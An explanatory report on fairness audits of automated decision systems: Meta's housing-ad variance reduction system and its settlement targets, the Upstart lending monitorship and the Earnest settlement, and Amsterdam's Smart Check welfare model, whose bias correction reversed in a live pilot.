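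Meta assigns a user to a race if the probability is above 50%, so it would count this user as Black. With a threshold of 60%, it would count the user as unknown and leave their impressions out. A higher threshold leads to fewer mistakes but covers fewer people. Mistakes can hide discrimination, because counting some Black users as white and some white users as Black mixes the two groups and makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

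Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work backward to an individual's estimated race.

### Correcting the skew through bids

While a housing ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the ad's variance and adjusts the bids to reduce it. In the example of the flat, multiplying the bid for a man by 1.5 raises the ad's total value from 0.25 to 0.35, so it beats the competitor's 0.30. Multiplying the bid for a woman by 0.7 lowers the value from 0.35 to 0.26, so it loses. Both changes make the audience more balanced, but the first does so by showing the ad to more men at a higher price, and the second only by showing it to fewer women.

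The machine-learning module that makes these adjustments receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not anyone's sex or race. It has learned from past data whether a higher or lower bid is likely to reduce the variance. Advertisers don't find out how it changed their bids or what that cost them.

### The targets and the results

The settlement requires only a certain percentage of housing ads in each four-month period, called the coverage target, to stay under the thresholds. The targets rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed level. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the coverage Meta achieved in three of the periods.

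| Variance limit | Target, early 2023 | Achieved, January–April 2023 | Target from the end of 2023 | Achieved, September–December 2023 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

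Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets, which covers all ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions are exempt. The targets also allow some covered ads to exceed the variance limits by any amount. For the 10% limit for race, up to 19% of covered ads may do so.

Coverage rose over time, which suggests that Meta improved the system. But the figures start after the system's launch, so they don't show how skewed housing ad delivery was before then.

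### What Guidehouse could check

Meta reported the coverage figures, and Guidehouse, a consulting firm, verified them. The settlement calls for an "independent third-party" reviewer, but Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, so by most definitions its review is closer to a contracted audit than an independent one. The Justice Department could have rejected the choice, and the settlement excluded any firm that either side had already employed in the case.

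For each housing ad, Guidehouse received a scrambled identifier, the dates, and the eligible and actual impressions by sex and estimated race. It recalculated every ad's variance and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but not that the impression counts were right, because Guidehouse received only totals, ran no test ads and had no data on what advertisers paid.

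To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented about 10,000 people, with names and postcodes drawn from the census, and assigned them random ad impressions. Guidehouse and Meta then processed the same data separately. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of five reports with that title, concluded that Meta had applied BISG correctly, but found that two of Meta's choices could change the results considerably.

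Noise was one source of error in the measurements. Meta ran the data 30 times with new noise each time, and the measured variance for one invented ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% although its impressions never changed. On average, the noise made Meta look worse. Coverage at the 10% limit was 85.3% with noise and 96.0% without it. Meta's own tests also found that noise tends to raise the variance. Guidehouse later identified exceptions, including one for ads with few impressions, but judged that they didn't affect compliance.

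The other choice was the 50% threshold for assigning race. At that threshold, Guidehouse calculated 54.2% coverage at the 5% limit. When it raised the threshold to 60%, coverage fell to 12.9% at the 5% limit and to 59.5% at the 10% limit. Guidehouse still accepted 50%, since lenders and regulators commonly use thresholds of 50% to 60%. These numbers don't apply to real ads, and part of the drop may come from counting fewer people, which makes random differences larger. But at the end of 2023 Meta beat its race targets at the 10% limit by little more than one percentage point, so rerunning the real data with the 60% threshold would have been a valuable check.

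The review did uncover a fault in Meta's sampling. Meta calculates the eligible ratios from a sample of users, normally 6,000 per ad. While following up Guidehouse's tests, Meta discovered that its software had often returned too few users. In late 2023, only 73.2% of samples were complete. In its March 2024 report, Guidehouse estimated that this could have inflated coverage by less than the margin by which Meta had passed. By the summer of 2024, the sampling met Meta's own standard, according to Guidehouse's fifth report.

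The settlement lets the reviewer request any information needed to verify that Meta is meeting the targets, and lets a court resolve disputes. Because this right is limited to verifying the targets, it doesn't clearly cover prices or the number of different people an ad reached.

### Three weaknesses in the terms

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet every target without giving more people access to housing ads.

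They first object that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, half of its impressions go to each sex. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

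The settlement also permits levelling down, which means making groups equal by taking from the better-off group without giving more to the other. Suppose an ad gets 400 impressions among men and 600 among women. Meta could bring the variance to zero by cutting impressions among women to 400. Men would gain nothing and the advertiser would lose 200 impressions, but the targets don't prevent the total from falling.

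The last problem is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward coverage as an ad with a million. Meta could therefore leave its largest campaigns uncorrected and still comply. To estimate the potential effect, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. A small number of large campaigns received most of the ads' 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race allows Meta to miss the limit on 19% of ads. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, whereas a random 19% of ads would account for about 19%. Under the 61% target at the 5% limit, the exempt ads could account for 90.3% of impressions.

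This calculation shows what the terms allow, not what Meta did, and housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones. Coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. This is weak evidence against selective application, because an ad with 1,000 impressions is still very small. Guidehouse had the impression counts for every ad, so it could have settled the question by calculating the compliant ads' share of all impressions. The researchers recommend that the reviewer do this, and that future targets apply separately to small and large campaigns.

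The terms also leave out most of the characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The lawsuit alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as race and sex. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn based on the researchers' paper, Ebadolahi (2025) points out that the system corrects only for sex and race. It doesn't cover combinations such as Black women either.

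### Running the same ad with and without the system

Imana and colleagues also tested the system itself, using only the access any advertiser has. Meta switches the system on when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. The researchers took six ads for other things and declared one copy of each as housing. The ads were for a hair product marketed to Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. The researchers couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta might reject the undeclared copies.

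They built audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Testing six ads separately for race and sex, three times each, produced 36 pairs.

The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on. This is somewhat circular, since it assumes that the system works. But the estimate, 42% Black and 45% male, is more credible because it was close to the make-up of the people on the lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, 43% Black and 45% male.

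| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by race | Above 10% in all 18 tests | Below 10% in all 18, and below 5% in 15 |
| Variance by sex | Already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests | Lower still in some tests |
| People reached | – | 9.82% fewer on average |
| Cost per 1,000 people reached | – | 12.02% higher on average |

So the system met the settlement's requirement, at least for race, but advertisers reached fewer people for the same money. The hair product ad also showed evidence of levelling down. In four of its six pairs, both groups saw less of the ad when the system was on. In a fifth pair, one group saw much less of it and the other didn't see correspondingly more.

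The experiments were small, and none of the ads was for housing. The two copies had different audiences, so they may also have faced different competition, although repeating each test reduces that risk. The tests can't show whether Meta treats large campaigns differently, because a $20 ad is the kind Meta would cover if it applied the limit selectively.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, without publishing any targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, not far below the 60–65% without the system. One ad on three audiences isn't much evidence, but it suggests the voluntary version is considerably weaker than the one a court can enforce.

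### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether fairness had to reduce reach, the researchers tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of cases, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

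Splitting the budget means that ads for each group are paid for only from that group's share, so a group that is cheaper to reach or more responsive can't use up the whole budget. It doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach, and Imana and colleagues don't present it as a finished solution. They have good evidence for their narrower conclusion that the higher costs came from how Meta built its system and weren't inherent in the settlement's goal.

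Most advertisers couldn't set a separate budget for each race themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience. Meta could do it for them with the estimates of race it already makes, but it might hesitate for legal reasons. Separate budgets use race more openly than a module that never receives anyone's race, so they could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

### The case for the settlement, and its end date

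Before the launch, the Justice Department judged that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances. The results of the paired campaigns support this for race, by the settlement's measure. The department also called the agreement the first to put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court supervision, and its officials hoped that other companies would follow.

Meta denied breaking the law, but Justice Department (2022) filings show that it joined the government in asking the court to approve the agreement. The agreement avoided a trial and required Meta to use race only in totals, with protections against identifying individuals. Meta defends the noise in its data by saying that it helps prevent such identification and on average counts against the company.

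The best argument for a numerical limit is that it is easy to enforce. Without one, the government would have had to prove in court that Meta's delivery algorithms were discriminatory. The limit allowed a shortfall to be identified by calculation, and if Meta had missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the dispute could have gone to a judge. The drawback is that a company will build whatever meets the target, and this one covered the balance of impressions but not how many people saw the ads or what advertisers paid. An online lender that agreed to outside monitoring had no such limit imposed on its model.

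Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. The targets and the reviewer's checks apply only during the settlement's term, and the settlement doesn't oblige Meta to keep the system running afterward. The Fair Housing Act would still apply to Meta's ads, but there would be no agreed number to measure them against.

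## An online lender and the search for a less discriminatory model

In December 2020, the online lending platform Upstart agreed to let outsiders test its credit model for discrimination. Unlike Meta, it did not agree to a numerical limit on disparities, so it could keep a model with a large racial gap in approvals unless a less discriminatory alternative predicted repayment about as well. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model until March 2024. It found that Black applicants had a markedly lower approval rate than white applicants, and that another model would probably have narrowed the gap while being slightly less accurate. Upstart and the firm never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

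### The agreement

Upstart's platform, launched in 2014, uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans on behalf of partner banks and investors. It draws on some unusual data, such as where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of four public reports with that title, takes no position on the claim.

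The advocacy group and a civil rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, then negotiated with Upstart. Under the Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the monitoring, whatever the monitor concluded. So this was a contracted audit, although two of Upstart's critics had agreed on the choice of firm and Upstart couldn't dismiss the firm without good cause.

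The two groups promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but nobody could enforce that promise in court. If Upstart refused, the groups could end the agreement and sue.

Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates earn $44,000 on average at those colleges and $50,000 at other colleges. If graduates of one of the minority colleges earn $48,400, which is 10% above the average for that group, the model treats their college like one in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000, also 10% above average. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its findings don't show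 whether the original complaint was right.

### What the monitor could see

In its second report, from November 2021, Relman Colfax describes how Upstart's system evaluates loan applicants. An applicant must first meet the basic requirements of at least one partner bank. Upstart's model then predicts how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early. Early repayment reduces the interest a lender earns. Pricing software turns the predictions into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

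The monitor and its statistical consultants had the list of possible inputs, records of applicants and borrowers, the pricing software and Upstart's own measure of accuracy. They built a close copy of the core model and could check their results by retraining models inside Upstart's systems. This let them test changes to the model, which auditors with black-box access can't do.

The agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's results on specific tests, so the public reports don't give the impact ratios.

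The monitor estimated race from surnames and addresses, much as Meta does, but without assigning each person to one group. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted half toward each group. The monitor didn't examine Upstart's marketing, so it couldn't tell whether some groups were less likely to apply.

### Looking for proxies among the inputs

Upstart's inputs did not include any protected characteristics, but a close proxy could have the same effect. Relman Colfax defines a close proxy as an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic.

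The monitor looked for proxies by training simpler models to guess borrowers' race, sex and age group from Upstart's inputs. It compared their guesses with random ones that matched each group's share of borrowers. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct.

| Characteristic | Random guesses | Better of two models using Upstart's inputs |
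|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor concluded that the improvements for race and sex were too small to suggest proxies, and no single input stood out for either. This conclusion is a judgement call, especially for sex. The inputs clearly predicted age, as is common in credit data, because older people have had more time to build a credit history.

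An input can reveal a borrower's age and still be useful for other reasons. To check whether this was true of the suspect inputs, the monitor trained Upstart's model with and without them, first only on borrowers under 62 and then only on borrowers aged 62 or over. If the inputs only revealed which side of 62 a borrower was on, removing them would make no difference within either group. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference in at least one group, so they weren't acting solely as proxies for age.

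As a precaution, the monitor recommended a tighter cap on the number of years since graduation that the model could distinguish. With a cap of 20 years, for instance, the model would treat someone who graduated 40 years ago like someone who graduated 20 years ago. Upstart agreed to a tighter cap.

These tests can't rule out proxies altogether. A machine-learning model combines its inputs in complicated ways, and a combination might reveal race even if no single input does.

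### Gaps in approval and price

For approvals, the monitor calculated impact ratios against a fixed comparison group, such as white applicants. It considered a gap large enough to matter if the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule, which the monitor argued makes sense for automated lending because developers can build alternative models and measure their effects fairly easily. The monitor didn't adjust for credit scores because the way a lender uses them may itself cause an avoidable gap.

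For prices, it used the standardised mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average rate for the group} - \text{average rate for the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of rates among all applicants}}$$

The threshold for the standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.30. If Black applicants' interest rates averaged 22%, white applicants' averaged 20% and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the SMD would be 0.25, so the gap wouldn't count as large enough to matter.

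In early 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and it was still below that level in early 2022. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of those gaps reached the threshold. Because the ratios are secret, readers can't tell whether Black applicants' approval ratio was 0.89 or far lower.

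The size of the approval gap also depends on the bank, because a bank with a low maximum interest rate rejects people whom another bank would accept at a higher rate. For its detailed analysis of early 2021, the monitor used a partner bank with the highest maximum rate, so the gap may have been wider at stricter banks.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Even if that explains the gap, a lender can still have a duty to use a model that narrows it.

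### Training and comparing candidate models

A lender whose model uses hundreds of overlapping inputs can often drop some of them without losing much accuracy. If an input contributes heavily to the racial gap and only slightly to accuracy, dropping it may produce a less discriminatory alternative. Testing the removal of one input at a time isn't enough, because the effect of dropping one depends on which others remain.

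The monitor therefore used software to search through many combinations of inputs. For each combination, the software adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, trained a new model, and measured its error and the gaps between groups. None of the models used race as an input. The monitor used its estimates of race only to compare the results.

An analyst can plot the candidates with prediction error on one axis and the impact ratio on the other. This invented example has three candidates:

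| Model | Increase in error | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | – | 50% | 41% | 0.82 |
| Candidate A | 4 points | 50% | 44% | 0.88 |
| Candidate B | 8 points | 50% | 43% | 0.86 |
| Candidate C | 15 points | 50% | 46.5% | 0.93 |

The lender can discard B, because A is both more accurate and less discriminatory. The choice among the others depends on how much accuracy the lender is prepared to lose. If it accepts no loss, it keeps the current model. If it accepts a loss of up to 10 points, it chooses A, and if it accepts up to 20, it can choose C.

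The monitor would also reject a candidate that created a large new gap for another group, made an existing large gap worse, or predicted risk much less accurately for another group. For example, it would not recommend C if C reduced the approval ratio for women from 0.95 to 0.88.

### Two alternatives to Upstart's model

Most of the real candidates lost too much accuracy or did nothing to narrow the gap. In its third report, from September 2022, Relman Colfax focused on two that did better, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

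| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher, but unpublished | At least 0.90 |
| Number of applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% higher | 10.5% higher |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more from either model, because it receives a fee for each loan. Its partners would have borne the expected losses and might have taken their money elsewhere if the losses had continued. The profit estimates treat the current model's predictions as correct, which favours that model. In a separate test on past loans, all three models predicted too many defaults, and Model 4 did so the least.

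Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying borrowers who would default, so its extra error must have come mainly from predicting early repayment. Errors of that kind matter to investors, but they are less likely than errors in predicting default to leave borrowers with loans they can't repay.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the same method to search for alternatives to its new and future models.

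### How much accuracy is too much to lose

Under the official commentary on the federal credit rules, the test is whether the lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the monitor knew of no court that had applied this test to a comparable search.

The monitor's answer starts from the fact that no one knows exactly how accurate a model will be after launch. Upstart estimates accuracy by cross-validation. It divides past loans into several equal parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until it has tested every part. If the errors on $k$ parts have a standard deviation of $s$, the uncertainty in their average is roughly

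$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For Upstart's model, the standard error was 10 points with five parts. The monitor proposed accepting an alternative if its average error was within one standard error of the current model's average. It reasoned that Upstart already accepts that much uncertainty when it launches a model, so an alternative within that range should also meet the company's needs. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 didn't.

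Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. Upstart tests two models on the same parts of the data and compares their errors on each part. Suppose the current model's errors on five parts are 470, 485, 500, 515 and 530. The average is 500 and the standard error is about 10.6. If an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every part, it averages 505, so the monitor's rule accepts it. But because the alternative is worse on every part, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

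Upstart has the better statistical argument. Uncertainty that affects both models equally has little bearing on which is better, just as a shop owner whose daily takings vary by $100 would still notice losing $50 every day. The monitor's limit also depends on the number of parts. With 15 parts, the limit would have been closer to 5 points and Model 2 would still have passed, though the monitor thought that limit was probably too narrow.

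But a real difference can still be too small to matter, and this is the monitor's stronger argument. Developers train the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. A lender that refuses any measurable loss will rarely adopt an alternative, however thorough its search. In its final report, from March 2024, Relman Colfax warned that such testing could become "window-dressing". Other lenders accept a limited loss, and some allow a common measure of accuracy to fall by up to 5%.

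Upstart replied that, unlike a bank, it sells accurate predictions to lenders and investors, who can withdraw their money if the predictions get worse. Its practice suggests that it can tolerate a small loss of accuracy, since it typically doesn't replace a model for an improvement of less than one point. But Model 2 would have meant a much larger loss of 4.8 points.

The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. A limit stated in money or in unpaid loans would be easier to defend than either side's rule, because it would measure what the lender needs. The estimated 3.6% fall in partners' profit is a starting point for such a limit, but someone would have to check it against how real loans performed.

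### Whether an alternative still works on new data

An experiment on later loans provides the best evidence that small losses of accuracy may not matter. The monitor trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of the data.

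This is encouraging but not conclusive. The monitor used data that included the 2019 loans to choose which inputs to drop, and this may have helped the alternative model. The monitor also tested a simplified version of Upstart's model, and only on people who had received loans, so it couldn't count good borrowers whom Upstart had turned away.

The experiment also measured only accuracy, not whether the smaller racial gap persisted. The published improvements for Models 2 and 4 come from 100,000 applicants in one quarter of 2021. The best of many candidate models may by luck look fairer than it is, but this effect is probably small with so many applicants, and the improvements were statistically significant. A bigger risk is that the applicants change. If a new advertising campaign attracts people with different credit histories, the inputs that the monitor dropped may no longer be the ones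 that cause the gap. A lender therefore needs to measure the gap again on later applicants.

Upstart's case doesn't show how often other lenders could find a less discriminatory model. Relman Colfax cites research suggesting that a fairer model may not have to be less accurate, but the firm has commonly found that fairer models lose some accuracy. How often a search succeeds therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the lender is willing to lose.

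### What Upstart accepted

Upstart adopted nearly everything else. It tests for proxies and disparate impact, and it searches for alternatives when a group's approval ratio is below 0.90. It also developed a search technique, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and provides feedback to help the first reduce them. But to limit costs, Upstart planned to use the technique to narrow approval gaps only when a ratio was below 0.80. The monitor wanted that threshold set at 0.90. It did not verify Upstart's account of how well the technique works.

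Upstart also proposed a lending programme that would offer lower interest rates to disadvantaged groups, targeted by census area. US law allows such programmes. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to take part, without judging the programme's merits.

The monitoring ended there. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), an Upstart executive said the monitor had "confirmed our model does not lead to pricing disparities". That overstates the finding, because the monitor found only that the disparities were below the threshold. The executive also said that Upstart's own measures achieve the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Outsiders can't check this because the final report has no newer measurement of the approval gap.

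The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had separately required Upstart to test its model by group and research less discriminatory alternatives. A company can meet this kind of research requirement without adopting any of the alternatives.

### Earnest and the duty to govern a model

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the student lender Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, a step that comes before any debate over less discriminatory alternatives. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million but denied breaking the law.

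In its settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college until 2017. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. It also alleged that, until 2023, Earnest automatically rejected anyone who wasn't a citizen and didn't have at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

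Other allegations concerned how Earnest built and used its models. Until 2018, staff could override a model's recommendation without a written policy on when to do so, and could offer someone at a top law firm a better rate than their score justified. Earnest then designed another model at least partly to replicate such decisions. Company policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received a certificate. Rejected applicants sometimes received the wrong explanation because the software's menu of reasons didn't include the real one.

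The settlement therefore relies heavily on development governance. Earnest has to:

- appoint a team, with a named head, to oversee its algorithms
- let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions
- test its lending models every year, and after events such as an update or a credible complaint from staff
- keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results
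- record each applicant's data, the model's prediction, the decision and any later default.

Earnest must also stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, and report regularly on its compliance (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

The records would let an auditor run most of the tests that Relman Colfax ran on Upstart. But the clause on annual testing doesn't specify how large a gap is too large or how much accuracy Earnest should give up to reduce it, so Earnest could test every year and still end up in the same dispute as Upstart.

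Massachusetts relied on its own consumer protection law as well as federal credit law. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting* reports that federal credit rules dropped disparate impact in July 2026. The state law has become more important since then.

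## Amsterdam's welfare model: safeguards during development and an unexpected result

Massachusetts made Earnest oversee, test and document its models after accusing it of discrimination. Amsterdam set up similar safeguards before it used Smart Check, a machine-learning model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city asked welfare recipients for advice, tested the model and corrected a bias against migrants. But in a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed. The corrected model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and the city abandoned it.

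The details are public because Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them the code, several versions of the model and its documentation. European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. Third-party audits rarely get this much access, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, reports that evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave is still limited.

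The arrangement required some trust. Lighthouse Reports discloses in its published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, that when officials reran parts of the analysis, they couldn't exactly reproduce the city's earlier figures for the corrected model, although the conclusions were the same.

### Why the city wanted a model

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and some fell into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

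Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to show that a city could do better. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. But missing an error can hurt the applicant too, who may have to repay the money later. The city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). The city forecast that Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, while investigating fewer applicants.

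### Inputs, outside review and the recipients' council

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff could see what raised a person's score. The city would investigate applications that scored above 0.56.

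An interpretable model can still learn from bad examples. Amsterdam's model was trained to predict past staff judgements of which applications were "investigation-worthy". Like cost in the health-care score, these judgements were only a stand-in for what mattered, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads an AI laboratory that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group's applications as suspicious.

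The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. Its members objected to the use of year of birth, among other inputs, and the developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs.

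These changes didn't satisfy the council. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

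### Who counts as wrongly flagged

The city defined fairness by the false positive share:

$$\text{false positive share} = \frac{\text{people in the group whom the model wrongly flagged}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

Amsterdam chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the applicant, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. The measure is also practical because the city can calculate it by checking only the people the model flagged. Other measures require checking the remaining applications for errors too.

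Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: share of the model's flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people who didn't merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

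The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of its flags against them were mistaken.

The city's measure can also hide a gap between the groups. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants didn't merit investigation. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, it would have considered the groups equal. But the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

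### The test before use

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

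The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which developers of such systems rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't fix the bias.

### How reweighting works

The team tried reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. The standard formula, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out, gives each case the weight

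$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The numerator is the share of cases that would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that have it in the data. Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, 600 of people with a Western nationality and 400 of people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 40% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western cases investigation-worthy, which comes to half of all cases.

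| Past cases | Number in the data | Number if group and label were unrelated | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

After weighting, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group's total. If non-Western applicants tend to have more registered addresses, for example, the model is now less likely to treat extra addresses as suspicious. The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

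On the 2021–22 applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that merited investigation. The city announced in *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register's public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

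The team had corrected only for nationality, however, so the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had also widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't analyzed bias by whether applicants had children.

The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Flags against non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and when a model flags them more cautiously, its flags are likely to be right even more often. Closing one gap doesn't always widen another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

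Ionescu and colleagues studied these side effects in 3,000 rounds of simulated data with six types of model. They found that reweighting narrows gaps partly by making results worse for one group. When the group with more true cases was a minority, a standard model missed 30.7% of that group's cases before reweighting and 36.8% afterwards. That increase accounted for about three-quarters of the narrowing. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so developers who checked only accuracy wouldn't have seen the shift.

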